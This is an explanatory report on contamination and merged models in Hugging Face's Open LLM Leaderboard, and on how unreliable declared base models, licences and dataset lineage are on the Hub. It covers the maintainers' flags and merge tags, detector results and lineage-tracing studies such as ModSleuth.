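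Two days later, users were discussing a wider problem in thread 474, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. Nectar, another preference dataset, also contained TruthfulQA prompts. A user, HDiffusion, listed ten suspect models from the leaderboard's top twenty, including Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct. But documentation showed that Upstage had trained SOLAR on a copy of UltraFeedback from which AI2 had removed the TruthfulQA prompts, so the list was corrected to clear SOLAR and a fine-tune of it called meow.

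The other eight models all descended from LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, which its maker had tuned on Nectar. Two copies of a merge called trinity-v1 contained LeoScorpius. Another model, go-bruins-v2.1.1, was built on trinity-v1, and a further merge contained go-bruins. HDiffusion was relying on memory for two models whose pages no longer existed. If the list was right, a single fine-tuning run had affected eight of the top twenty models.

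Nathan Habib, the maintainer in charge of contamination detection, tested models from the list and reported that they were contaminated on at least TruthfulQA. The maintainers flagged them and began hiding flagged models by default. Habib said testing every model would take too much computation, so the maintainers would rely on users to report suspicious ones.

### From una-cybertron to NeuralBeagle14

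LeoScorpius had suspicious ancestors of its own. It began as a merge of MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling with Marcoroni-7B-v3, which in mid-December led the leaderboard with an average of 72.5. In January 2024 a user called rishiraj described how Marcoroni had spread, in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*. Together with users' lists of untagged merges, the replies give this line of descent:

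| Model | Made from | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Cybertron | una-cybertron-7b-v2 and MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Merge |
| MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | MetaMath-Cybertron and Starling-LM-7B-alpha | Merge |
| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | Fine-tune (DPO) |
| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Marcoroni-7B-v3 and Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 | Merge |
| distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Fine-tune |
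| Beagle14-7B | distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp and UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1 | Merge |
| NeuralBeagle14-7B | Beagle14-7B | Fine-tune |

The first model, una-cybertron-7b-v2, was another of fblgit's. The maintainers had flagged its successor, version 3, but not version 2, which rishiraj suspected because both used the same dataset. Part of MetaMath-Mistral-7B's training data consisted of rephrased GSM8K prompts, so Fourrier assumed that every model trained on that data was at least partly contaminated. That assumption depends on which prompts the data's makers rephrased, because GSM8K has separate training and test questions. One user asked whether fine-tuning on a benchmark's training questions was allowed, and nobody in the thread replied.

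The case against Marcoroni is stronger, because its makers named their data. In *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3*, they listed three preference datasets, including Nectar and a version of UltraFeedback, and said they had removed possible duplicates. They didn't say whether this removed the TruthfulQA prompts. Marcoroni could also have inherited the effects of those prompts from Starling, another model trained on Nectar. Fine-tuning on test questions changes a model's weights, and a merge inherits part of that change, so the maker of a merge can pass on contamination without having seen the dataset.

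Marcoroni's scores are more ambiguous evidence. Phil337, a regular tester, pointed out that the model scored five points higher than its parent on TruthfulQA but lower on a private test, at 57 against 61. The makers replied that they had first uploaded faulty weights, and Phil337 tested the corrected version and found it much better. Phil337 also suggested that the TruthfulQA gain could be innocent, because fine-tuning a SLERP merge might make it rely less on its base model, including the falsehoods the base had learned.

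Nobody in these threads reported a detector result for Marcoroni. Its makers deleted it from the Hub, and the maintainers labelled its results "deleted" and closed the case. Fourrier explained that they didn't usually flag deleted models, because these no longer appeared on the leaderboard. Other models still contained copies of Marcoroni's weights, and the deletion made those models harder to check.

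This line of descent is well documented and Marcoroni was probably contaminated, but nobody measured how much of the effect survived two more merges and two more fine-tunes. One user went further than this evidence and called Beagle14 and NeuralBeagle14 "definitely contaminated". The same user said there was no proof against Beagle14's other parent, UNA-TheBeagle. In *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)*, another maker alleged that UNA-TheBeagle descended from an Intel model trained on GSM8K data, and fblgit answered that it came from an older version. Maxime Labonne, who made both Beagle14 models, wanted all of these models flagged, including Labonne's own, and started rebuilding "this merge pyramid" from other parents.

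The maintainers' records also had gaps. The leaderboard's code held a list of flagged models, each with a link to a discussion thread. In *flag model*, Habib left an entry for a merge of Marcoroni and go-bruins that pointed to thread 474. The link doesn't show which parent was the problem.

This mattered when users reported MistralTrix, the model that had taken an hour to fine-tune. Its parent was a merge of two flagged models, and both flags linked to thread 474. When MistralTrix's maker searched that thread for the two models' names, the search found only a new comment reporting MistralTrix. Fourrier thought somebody had either linked the wrong thread or edited a comment afterwards, and proposed keeping a table of flags, the reasons for them and who reported each model.

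In *[FLAG] CultriX/MistralTrix-v1*, the user kno10 traced one of the two parents back through go-bruins, trinity-v1 and LeoScorpius to Nectar. The evidence for one link was in a screenshot, so a text search couldn't find it. The screenshot also showed the name quantum-dpo-v0.1, whereas the merge contained quantum-v0.01, and kno10 treated them as the same model. kno10 could only guess why the second parent was flagged.

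### What the tests could show

The detector compared the probabilities that a model assigned to test questions with those assigned by a reference model. Fourrier described the detector's result of 0.99 as a 99% chance of contamination. But the tool labels this figure as the percentage of results below 0.1, which isn't the probability that the model is contaminated.

The result also depended heavily on the set-up. The maintainers reported 0.96 for trinity-v1 on TruthfulQA. In *Discussion thread*, the forum's main thread on detection methods, one user spent a day trying to reproduce that score and never got above 0.75. The user asked which reference model the maintainers had used, but got no answer in the thread. Yeyito, who had built a public version of the detector, got 0.35 with plain Mistral 7B as the reference, and thought trinity-v1 looked no more contaminated than the average Mistral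 fine-tune.

GSM8K had the opposite problem, because almost every Mistral fine-tune got a high result. With Llama 7B as the reference, even the original Mistral model got 0.91. Yeyito suspected this was only because Llama was so bad at mathematics. If so, the detector was partly measuring the difference in ability between the two models.

Later research suggests that some of the suspicion was justified. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K and found signs that many models, including Mistral's, had overfit to the original benchmark. Some of what users blamed on merging may therefore have started in the base models.

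In *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, Mathis (2025) found that none of the techniques tested, alone or combined, could reliably detect contaminated mathematics questions. Mathis thinks this was because the questions had entered the training data accidentally during large-scale pretraining. Contamination from fine-tuning, as in the leaderboard cases, may be easier to detect.

One case needed no detector because the model's maker, udkai, described how it was tuned. Replying to fblgit in *so whats the hypothesis?*, udkai described tuning a leading model on 1,200 slightly altered Winograd schemas, the kind of puzzle used in Winogrande, and said that three other scores had gone up too. HDiffusion, in *[ flag ] udkai/Garrulus*, asked for the resulting model, Garrulus, to be flagged so that nobody would merge it by mistake.

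People merged Garrulus into other models anyway. When SimSim93, in *Report*, told one maker that a merge contained Garrulus, the maker agreed that the merge should be flagged but didn't know how to do it. A milder version of Garrulus, called Turdus, spread further. Turdus was a fine-tune of NeuralMarcoro14-7B, a descendant of Marcoroni. According to udkai, Turdus scored 73.38 on ARC, against its parent's 71.42, and 67.11 on TruthfulQA, against 65.64. Its GSM8K score was lower, at 67.7 against 70.74. The average of the five tests other than Winogrande rose by 0.2 points, so contamination with Winogrande had only a small net effect on the others.

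In January 2024 every seven-billion-parameter model ranked above NeuralBeagle14 appeared to be contaminated, according to MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*. These models included several merges with Turdus or Garrulus, and one made from another of these merges. Some of the makers had listed the contaminated model on their merges' model cards.

Phil337 thought scores kept rising because merging added up the small amounts of contamination in each parent, so two models with an artificial boost of 1.5 points each would give a merge with a boost of nearly 3. Nobody in these threads tested this, and the arithmetic doesn't support it. If two parents learned the same test questions, averaging keeps the change they share but doesn't double it. A merge could still combine contamination on TruthfulQA from one parent with contamination on GSM8K from the other. Selection is a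 simpler explanation. Makers merged the highest scorers, some tuned the result on more contaminated data, and other makers then chose from the winners. Some of the rise may also have been real, since Hitit and colleagues later found that merging many fine-tunes by task arithmetic brought modest gains.

### The merge tag

In the second half of December 2023, a model maker called ajibawa-2023 asked for a separate leaderboard for merges. They complained that people put all their effort into a full fine-tune, and soon somebody merged it with other models and took the top places. Fourrier turned down the request in *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models* because some merges were high quality, but suggested a category that users could filter. A colleague had already begun adding a "merge" tag to models on the Hub, and anyone could propose adding it to a model's metadata. The leaderboard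 then showed which models had the tag.

The system relied on makers to label their own models. Once the maintainers began hiding labeled merges by default, some makers removed the tag to get their models back into the main view. Around the turn of the year, clefourrier responded in *Announcement* with a mechanism that automatically flagged any model identified as a merge without the right metadata. Makers could clear the flag by adding the tag, because the leaderboard reread the metadata every hour. A volunteer also listed dozens of untagged models near the top of the leaderboard, many of them merges of merges.

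The maker of Misted-7B called its flag false because the model had never had the tag. Fourrier replied that the missing tag was the problem, since the model's card contained a SLERP recipe with two parents. Other makers were right to object. SUS-Chat-34B was flagged despite being a direct fine-tune of Yi-34B, and Mistral AI's official Mixtral Instruct and two of the volunteer's own fine-tunes were also flagged. The volunteer said Fourrier had told them there was no way yet to remove a mistaken flag.

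Makers could also avoid detection by disclosing less. In *Flagging models with incorrect tags*, the volunteer, adamo1139, pointed to one publisher whose cards were blank templates and another who called the training data proprietary. adamo1139 suspected that both were hiding merges or contamination, but had no proof. The maintainers already required a licence and a card of a minimum length, but a maker could meet both requirements without naming any parents. Fourrier thought that hobbyists were following the big developers, who were also publishing less about their models. The leaderboard's own rules probably discouraged disclosure too, because a maker who listed every parent was easier to flag than one who listed none.

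### What counted as a merge

Fourrier defined a merge as a model that combines several others without keeping their individual weights. By this definition, a mixture of experts (MoE) wasn't a merge if its experts stayed separate. mergekit's MoEs meet the definition only in part, because they drop most parents' attention weights. Some users wanted to count any combination of two or more models as a merge. One noted that, with merges filtered out, the third-place model was an MoE containing two merges. Under the compromise in adamo1139's guide, an MoE needed the "merge" tag only if one of its experts came from a merge.

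Another maker had repeated some of a model's own layers and argued that this shouldn't count as a merge, because no second model was involved. The guide didn't count it either. This makes sense for lineage, since such a model has only one parent. But read literally, the definition also excludes a passthrough merge of two different models, because its layers are exact copies. That merge has two parents, each with its own training data and licence.

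Fine-tunes of merges did count as merges. One user pointed out that otherwise anybody could remove the label with a little extra training. Fine-tuning doesn't combine models, so in these cases the tag described a model's ancestry rather than how it was made. In *My model was disappeared*, a maintainer confirmed that the rule was there "for lineage purposes". Exempting MoEs made little sense for that purpose, because a maker could build one from eight undocumented fine-tunes without needing the tag, while a merge of two well-documented models needed it.

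Fourrier had also suggested numbering models by generation, with 0 for a pretrained model and one more for each round of fine-tuning or merging. This would have treated a fine-tune and a merge of the same depth alike. It would also have required makers to report their models' parents honestly, which was the original problem.

### The case for and against hiding merges

The maintainers' main argument was that merges usually had data and licences that were hard to trace, while most visitors wanted a model to use or fine-tune. Someone who fine-tunes a Llama model knows which pretrained model they started from and what is in the fine-tuning data. Fourrier wrote that the leaderboard now had "merges of merges of merges of deleted models", and that it was almost impossible to know what data they contained. Fourrier had also observed that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, good test results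 often didn't carry over to actual use.

Other users were more concerned about credit. One wrote that developers such as the makers of Starling and OpenChat were becoming hidden behind layers of derivative models, and proposed showing the original fine-tunes behind each merge. Another, adamo1139, said that merges were often good models but used no new data or training methods, so a researcher looking for the best method would find only a mixture of other people's methods.

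Many people who used the merges liked them. One preferred go-bruins-v2.1.1 for fantasy role-play to every other model they had tried, including much larger ones. Another valued it for its grasp of emotion and humour. Labonne asked for the merges of the time to be flagged, but thought they seemed better than the uncontaminated models. Phil337, one of the most persistent critics of merges, used trinity-v1 as a first choice and found that merges had fewer blind spots than their parent models. But Phil337 also found that Mixtral Instruct answered most of a set of hard questions that nearly every Mistral 7B model got wrong, although several merges had higher average scores.

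These were personal impressions, and a model that is good at role-play might be no better at arithmetic. They don't contradict the evidence of contamination, because a model can have inflated scores and still be better than its parents.

In the first half of 2024, the merge maker gate369 objected in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults* that the default settings hid merges alongside flagged and deleted models, which implied that their makers had done something wrong. gate369 had reached first place several times without appearing in the main view, and asked why MoEs were still visible. Even Phil337 thought the stigma was unfortunate, since most of the makers had good intentions. The maker of MistralTrix mistakenly thought the model was missing because of a contamination flag, and complained of being treated as guilty until proven innocent.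 Fourrier explained that the model had no flag yet and was hidden only because it was a merge.

### The second version and the closure

Hugging Face replaced all six tests in June 2024. It gave three reasons in its launch post: models were reaching human-level scores on several of the old tests, some of the tests contained errors, and some newer models showed signs of contamination. Contamination was mainly a problem on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Some models with high GSM8K scores scored close to zero on the new mathematics test. Contamination could explain the gap, but the new test was also much harder and required a strict answer format.

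By the time the new version came out, the maintainers had evaluated about 7,500 models and found that the community made little use of many of them. Some of the top models came from more than twenty successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. The maintainers also introduced a hand-picked list of recommended models and let users vote on which submissions to evaluate first. A copy of the second version's results on Hugging Face lists a base model and a generation number from 0 to 10 for each entry, much like the numbering Fourrier had suggested.

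fblgit, whose model had been at the centre of the December 2023 dispute, reported in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that models near the top were still labelled as non-merges, although their own pages described them as merges. fblgit gave a 32-billion-parameter model as an example and asked the maintainers to correct its label without flagging the model as contaminated. The maintainers said they would flag any such models that users reported.

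Makers were not always to blame for the mistakes. In *Incorrect hide filters on some models*, the owner of two merges explained that the leaderboard's data wrongly listed both as not merged and no longer available, so the filter for deleted models hid them. Anyone who used the data to count merges would have missed both.

The leaderboard closed in March 2025. In a post dated 14 March, burtenshaw called it completed and retired, and recommended several specialised leaderboards run by other groups. According to burtenshaw, the change was welcome because the community could now share the work of evaluation instead of relying on a single company. The post didn't mention merges or contamination. One user objected that the maintainers only needed to change the tests every few months, and that small developers now had nowhere to compare their models. Another, Quazim0t0, thanked the maintainers for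 an incentive to build better models and recalled reaching 112th place.

Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models. The Hub now has community-run leaderboards in its place and shows published test results on each model's page, according to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations*.

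## How reliable the declared base model is

The leaderboard's merge tag worked only if makers labelled their models honestly, and the Hub's record of parentage has the same weakness. A model's *declared parent* is whatever its publisher, or the publisher's software, enters in the model card, whether or not it is true.

### How the Hub builds a model tree

A model card is a text file with a block of metadata at the top. Publishers can fill in the block through a web form or by hand, and many software libraries fill it in when they upload a model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes two fields for lineage. The `base_model` field names one or more repositories, and a merge should list at least two. The `base_model_relation` field can be finetune, adapter, quantized or merge.

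If a publisher leaves the relation blank, the Hub infers it by a rule that the documentation doesn't give. Listing two or more base models presumably marks a model as a merge, and the files in the repository could identify an adapter or a quantized copy. "Finetune" would then cover everything else, including copies that nobody had trained further.

The Hub stores the result as a tag. In the metadata that Laufer and colleagues collected, a fine-tune's tag is "base_model:finetune:" followed by the parent's name. The Hub shows the base model on the child's page and lets users list all the models declared to be based on a given model. These links form what the site calls a model tree. Every link comes from the child's card, and the documentation mentions no step at which the parent's publisher confirms it.

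It also doesn't mention any check on whether the claim is true, such as comparing the two models' weights. Even simple mistakes get through. Stalnaker's *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* surveyed the 760,460 models on the Hub in July 2024. It found 675 models that named themselves as their own parent and 310 that named the same parent more than once, one of them 64 times. Stalnaker and six colleagues also published the survey as *The ML Supply Chain in the Era of Software 2.0* (2025). Stalnaker notes that a model with the wrong base model in its card runs normally, whereas somebody notices an error in an ordinary program's list of dependencies because the program needs a correct list to install.

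The fields also affect who sees a model. In May 2026 the Hub added a "Base only" switch that hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized copy from its list of models (Hugging Face, *Filter Models page by Base Models only*, 2026). If the switch relies on the same metadata, a derivative that names no parent is still listed with the original models. Publishers would then have a reason to leave the field blank, just as leaderboard makers had a reason to remove the merge tag.

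### How declarations go wrong

The simplest failure is an empty base model field. In *Add base model metadata to model card*, the user thesunday supplied the missing parents of a merge so that people could trace its genealogy, and the card soon listed them. An outsider can do this only if the parents' names appear somewhere else, such as in a merge recipe.

A publisher can also name a grandparent instead of the parent. Suppose someone fine-tunes another person's medical version of Llama and enters plain Llama as the base. Llama is an ancestor, and comparing weights would confirm the relationship, but the tree omits the medical model, along with its training data and licence.

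This choice can change how a family of models appears to be related. The longest chain in Stalnaker's survey has 40 models, starting with Cohere's Command R. The other 39 come from one publisher and run from Citaman/command-r-39-layer down to Citaman/command-r-1-layer, each declared as based on the one before it. If the publisher had entered Command R every time, the same 39 models would have looked like siblings. Stalnaker suggests that each may be an improved version, but the names make it seem more likely that someone removed one layer at a time.

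A merge's list of parents can be accurate but incomplete. For example, mergekit's card generator leaves out models loaded from a local folder. Readers can't detect the omission from the base model field alone, because a field that lists two models could describe a merge of two or of five.

Sometimes a model's declared parent is correct but its declared relation to that parent is wrong. In *docs*, Snider Virgil changed the relation for a model in the Lemma family, which descends from Google's Gemma 4, from "quantized" to "finetune". The publisher had merged changes into the weights, whereas quantization only reduces their precision. According to the note on the correction, the Hub uses these fields to rank search results and draw the model tree. The same note labels the publisher's own copy of Gemma a fine-tune but describes it as "our namespace fork". If that copy is unmodified, none of the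 four relations fits it.

Publishers may be using values beyond the four documented ones. The data table for *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) has eleven different values in its relation column. Publishers may have typed some of these themselves, or the people who compiled the table may have combined several relations into one entry.

A correct entry can also go out of date when the parent is renamed, because publishers identify it by name rather than by the permanent identifier the Hub gives every repository. Stalnaker found 596 models whose names had changed. One changed only its owner's name, from 222gate/Blurdus-7b-v0.1 to gate369/Blurdus-7b-v0.1. Another changed from aaditya/openbiollm-llama3-70b to aaditya/Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires the names of derivatives to start with Llama, so this owner may have made old references obsolete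 by following the licence. The Hub redirects old names to new ones, but Stalnaker could not tell how long the redirects last or what happens if someone else takes the old name.

A redirect doesn't help if the parent's makers have deleted it, as Marcoroni's did. Stalnaker could not match 2,501 declarations to any known model. Some of these parents may have been deleted, private or outside the Hub, and some names may have been misspelled. Another 16,477 declarations gave a model's name without its owner. "roberta-base" probably means the well-known model from Facebook AI, but 39 other repositories had the same name.

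Different records of the same model may also disagree. According to XR in *Merge multiple sources of parent models*, a family-tree tool on Hugging Face looks for a model's parents first in the base-model field, then in tags containing a slash, then in a file called merge.yml and finally in mergekit's recipe. It stops at the first source that gives an answer, so if the card lists two parents and the recipe lists three, the tool shows two. XR suggested combining the sources. The reply was that the results would probably be redundant and that there was no good way to combine them. But they would be redundant only if the sources agreed. Where they disagree, the tool could show each list separately so that users see the conflict.

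Software can add to the confusion. In *Specify `base_model` in metadata?*, Hugging Face staff member julien-c asked the publisher of an adapter to fill in the field. The publisher then noticed that mergekit writes two base-model entries by default when it extracts an adapter, which it does by compressing the difference between a fine-tune and its base. If the two entries were the fine-tune and the base, both were real ancestors, but publishers also declare a merge by listing two names.

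### How many models name a parent

Several large counts bear on this question, but they measure different things. They include the surveys by Stalnaker, Laufer and colleagues, and Horwitz and colleagues, as well as a running count in librarian-bots' *Base model explorer*, a tool on the Hub. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* gives figures for language models only, from a test of SemFin, a method for predicting missing metadata.

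| Source | Date of data | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker | July 2024 | 760,460 | 274,104 parent–child links |
| librarian-bots | Undated | 888,983 | 37.61% have base-model information |
| *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* | January 2025 | 317,133 language models | Possible parent for 93.46%, but only 150,951 usable links |
| Horwitz and colleagues | 2025 | Over 1.5 million | Fewer than 30% name a parent |
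| Laufer and colleagues | 2025 | 1.86 million | 67.04% have a model card |

Horwitz and colleagues also report that many models have no card at all. They put the share at over 50% in one place and over 60% in others, citing earlier papers for the higher number. This is different from the share of models that name no parent, because many models with cards don't name one either. The figure for missing cards is in doubt, since the count by Laufer and colleagues implies that only about a third of models had none.

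Estimates of the share of models that list a parent are closer together. Stalnaker's links could cover at most 36% of the models in that survey, and fewer if some merges have several links each. The librarian-bots count is undated, but its total would fit the size of the Hub in the second half of 2024. Horwitz and colleagues may have found a lower share because it fell as the Hub grew, or because they counted differently.

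Original base models have no parent to name, and neither do the many small models that people train from scratch, so these counts don't show that 70% of models have a missing parent. More than 5,600 of the models in Stalnaker's survey, for example, were called ppo-LunarLander-v2, after a simple game in which a program learns to land a spacecraft. None of the five counts measures how often publishers of derivatives leave out the parent, because that would require some other way to identify the derivatives, such as comparing weights.

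The figure of 93.46% looks much better because SemFin's makers also read each model's configuration file. Software often records in that file where it loaded the model from, but the recorded location isn't always useful. For PrunaAI/bigscience-bloomz-560m-bnb-4bit-smashed, it is /tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x, a temporary folder on somebody's computer. A person could guess the parent from the repository's name, but a program that reads only the configuration file could not. SemFin's makers discarded such entries, along with any parent outside their own sample, so some of the discarded parents were real models that lacked a task label or a configuration file.

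SemFin found no disagreements where the model card and the configuration file both named a parent. This is reassuring, but the two are not always independent, because the same training software can write both.

Their sample may also have been cut short by accident. It began with 1,048,575 models, exactly the number of rows an Excel sheet can hold below a header. Podstawski (2026) reports in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* that a crawl from the previous month already contained 1.2 million.

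### What licences show about lost information

Licence labels also change or disappear between parent and child models. Stalnaker found that the labels differed in 66,460 of 274,104 links, or 24%, while Laufer and colleagues found a change in 14.98% of 320,065 links. Blank labels may explain most of the gap between the two rates. In nearly a third of the links where Stalnaker found a difference, the parent had a licence and the child listed none. If those links weren't counted as differences, Stalnaker's rate would be about 16%.

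Stalnaker found that when a label was lost in a chain of models, later models restored it in only 15.9% of cases. Other documentation also shrinks. In the data from Laufer and colleagues, a child model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards marked as automatically generated. A short card does little harm if it links to a good one, but readers then rely on that link for the missing information.

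Some licence changes are legitimate. The owner of a model can release a derivative on new terms, and so can anyone with separate permission, as Cursor had for Kimi. But relicensing one's own work probably doesn't explain most changes, because in about 82% of the 53,151 chains that Stalnaker traced, the publisher of the last model owned no other model in the chain.

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 also let people release derivatives on different terms, provided they keep the original notices. Some licence changes may affect only the label. Where parent and child models had no licence in common, 18.5% of the changes involved the labels "unknown" or "other", which could stand for a custom licence with the same terms.

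The direction of a licence change is therefore more informative than the fact that it happened. Moving from MIT to Apache 2.0 is usually harmless, but moving from a non-commercial Creative Commons licence to MIT removes a restriction that the new publisher normally has no right to remove. Laufer and colleagues found a drift towards permissive labels that includes moves of this kind. When they arranged the twenty most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, 84% of changes followed it. For example, the Gemma licence requires publishers to give recipients a copy of Google's agreement. When publishers replaced it, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement.

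A correct licence label doesn't prove that a publisher followed the licence's naming rule. Of 3,335 models labelled with the Llama 3 licence, only 473 had names beginning with "llama3", according to Stalnaker. The real compliance rate is probably higher, because a search for that spelling would miss names beginning with "Llama-3".

SemFin fills in missing labels by predicting what the publisher would probably have chosen. With these predictions included, the share of licence patterns judged incompatible rose from 34.8% to 36.8%, most often because a non-commercial licence was followed by one that allows commercial use. But a predicted label can't establish that the publisher gave anyone permission.

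Two studies follow licences from datasets to models and then to applications on GitHub. They help to show which licence changes might be violations, although they don't measure changes between parent and child models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found licence conflicts in 17.5% of 79,667 links from dataset to model and 35.5% of 362,424 links from model to application. Those rates fell to 12.1% and 3.2% under the European Union's compatibility rules, and to 1.4% and 1.1% under rules from an earlier study.

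Most of the conflicts between models and applications involve licences written for AI, which the older rules don't cover well. Jewitt and colleagues report that these licences commonly require an application to include the model's original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. A permissive label on the application is therefore not a violation in itself. Some of the applications may also contain only code that downloads the model from the Hub, and it is debatable whether their developers are redistributing the model.

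*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reports on 232,270 complete three-item chains from dataset to application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared licence. Where all three items had one, permissive licences lasted to the end of the chain 95.1% of the time. Licences with stronger conditions, such as share-alike or non-commercial terms, lasted less than 7% of the time in every category.

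The 95.1% is weak evidence that developers pass licence information on, because most applications have permissive licences whatever they are built from and can match a permissive dataset by coincidence. The losses among stricter licences are better evidence. The wukong100m dataset prohibits commercial use and derivatives, yet Jewitt and colleagues found 89 models trained on it and none with a licence of that type. A lost label doesn't prove a violation, because courts have not settled when a trained model counts as a derivative of its data. The sample also covers only popular models whose publishers list their training data, and just 7.1% of models on the Hub list any.

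### When researchers treat declarations as fact

Researchers who map model families usually start with declared parents, because no other record covers so much of the Hub. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that they count only relationships publishers have logged. A missing parent splits one family into two, and a skipped generation makes a chain look too short. The statistics also describe the better-documented part of the Hub, so if publishers who name a parent are more careful about licences, the true rate of lost licences would be higher than these surveys suggest.

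The errors do more damage when researchers use the same declarations to test a method for recovering lineage. If a publisher named the grandparent as the base model and the method finds the real parent, the test counts the correct answer as an error. If many publishers make the same mistake, a method can learn to repeat it and score well.

Horwitz and colleagues predicted a model's missing metadata by giving it the most common label among its siblings. This gave the right licence 85% of the time and the right relation 80% of the time, compared with 49% and 61% for always guessing the most common label overall. But a prediction counted as right if it matched the publisher's label. If most siblings had wrongly dropped a non-commercial licence, the method would have dropped it too and counted as correct.

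SemFin's makers had a similar problem with the type of derivation. They inferred the type from keywords in configuration files, tags and model names, such as "instruct" in a name for fine-tuning, and labelled 47.31% of their sample this way. They then trained SemFin on these labels, so it learned to predict the result of a keyword search, including any mistakes.

Researchers can also lose correct declarations when they combine files. HuggingBench, a 2025 benchmark built from Hub data, includes a task in which programs recommend models to users, using graphs of facts about each model. Podstawski audited the benchmark and found that the numbering in three of its four graphs didn't match the numbering in the list of models. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct was number 17166 in the list, but in one graph that number belonged to an unrelated web application. In two graphs, the mismatch removed every lineage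 link between the listed models. Each file passed its own checks, and Podstawski found the error only by matching the files by name. Correcting it improved every method that used the graphs, by up to 73%.

HuggingBench also has a lineage task, in which a program must name the base of a derived model. Of its 2,055 test cases, 94% are fine-tunes. The benchmark's makers removed the metadata block from the model cards, but the remaining text often still named the parent. Podstawski wrote a simple program, with no training and no use of the graph, that lists the model names in a card in the order they appear. The correct parent was on the list in 54.3% of cases and came first in 54.2%, so when a card named the parent, it was almost always the first model mentioned.

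The task is scored by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the correct answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on, and averages the points. The card-reading program scored 0.542. The best result the benchmark's makers had reported was 0.559, from TransE, a method that learns from the pattern of links in the graph and ignores the text. Podstawski then ranked the names from the card first and TransE's answers after them, which raised the score to about 0.831. For the score to rise that much, TransE must have averaged at least 0.63 on the cases that card-reading missed.

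Podstawski recommends that future versions of the benchmark either hide model names in the model cards or report how well a program can do by reading them. Hiding the names would make the task harder, but the benchmark would still test only models whose parents are on record. A method for identifying parents is most needed for models whose publishers named none, and the benchmark has no answers for those.

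## Training data inherited from other models

Even a complete list of a model's ancestors would not show what data it had learned from. Each ancestor had its own datasets, and many of these are now partly produced by other models, which developers use to write practice questions, rephrase web pages, discard poor documents and grade answers. Using a model this way does not make it an ancestor, because the finished model contains none of its weights.

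### Datasets with ancestors

Datasets descend from one another much as models do. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to read the documentation of 83 widely used fine-tuning datasets, then that of their sources, and so on. The resulting map has 430 datasets and 971 links between them. Mathematics datasets had some of the longest chains of ancestors, because developers keep reworking a few collections such as GSM8K.

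Dataset makers can easily lose track of what they have already included. Li and colleagues found that 46.48% of the data in open-instruct-v1 was redundant, because an earlier dataset had entered it by more than one route. Test questions spread in the same way. Caco-1.3M contains 37.95% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics benchmark, because they were already in datasets its makers built on, although the makers never added Omni-Math itself. Marcoroni's descendants inherited contamination through merged weights, but a contaminated dataset can affect models with no common ancestor.

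### How ModSleuth traces dependencies

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, June 2026) introduced ModSleuth, a system that traces models and datasets together. ModSleuth runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Starting from one release, it gathers the developer's official documents, including technical reports, model and dataset cards, code and blog posts, and leaves out claims by third parties.

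ModSleuth then works out which names refer to the same thing. For example, "Olmo 3 32B" in a paper could mean any of several checkpoints. ModSleuth keeps a general entry for the family, with more specific entries below it, and attaches each claim to the most specific entry that the evidence supports. This avoids guessing which checkpoint a vague sentence refers to.

ModSleuth then rereads the documents and creates a link for each relationship, with a description and the supporting passages. It rejects links without evidence and combines duplicates. It flags conflicts between sources for an audit, and people decide the cases that the audit can't resolve. It then repeats the process for the upstream models and datasets it has found.

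The results depend on what counts as a dependency. Adhikesaven and colleagues call a dependency *direct* if it affects the target model's training or weights. This includes the starting checkpoint, the training data, and any model that generated, filtered or transcribed that data. It also includes the direct dependencies of those models, so the data used to train a filter counts even if its influence is faint. A dependency is *indirect* if it was not part of training but substantially influenced development, such as a model that graded test answers or a method the developers explicitly adopted. A model that appears only as a comparison in a results table does not count as either type.

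In four unusually well-documented releases, ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies that passed verification. The releases were Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the research institute Ai2, Nemotron 3 Super from NVIDIA, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. The longest chains of dependencies had eight hops and led to two versions of Olmo 3. The longest chain had three hops for SmolLM3's base model and two for DR Tulu.

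A broader count, which adds relevant links found while investigating the other releases, gives 1,654 verified dependencies, of which 1,191 are direct. Only 28 of the direct dependencies involve weights passing from one model to another, while 813 involve training data and 350 involve operations on that data, such as generating or filtering it. So even a perfect list of parent checkpoints would cover only about 2% of the direct links. That percentage doesn't measure influence, because a base model supplies every weight that a fine-tune starts with, while a filter might remove only a few pages.

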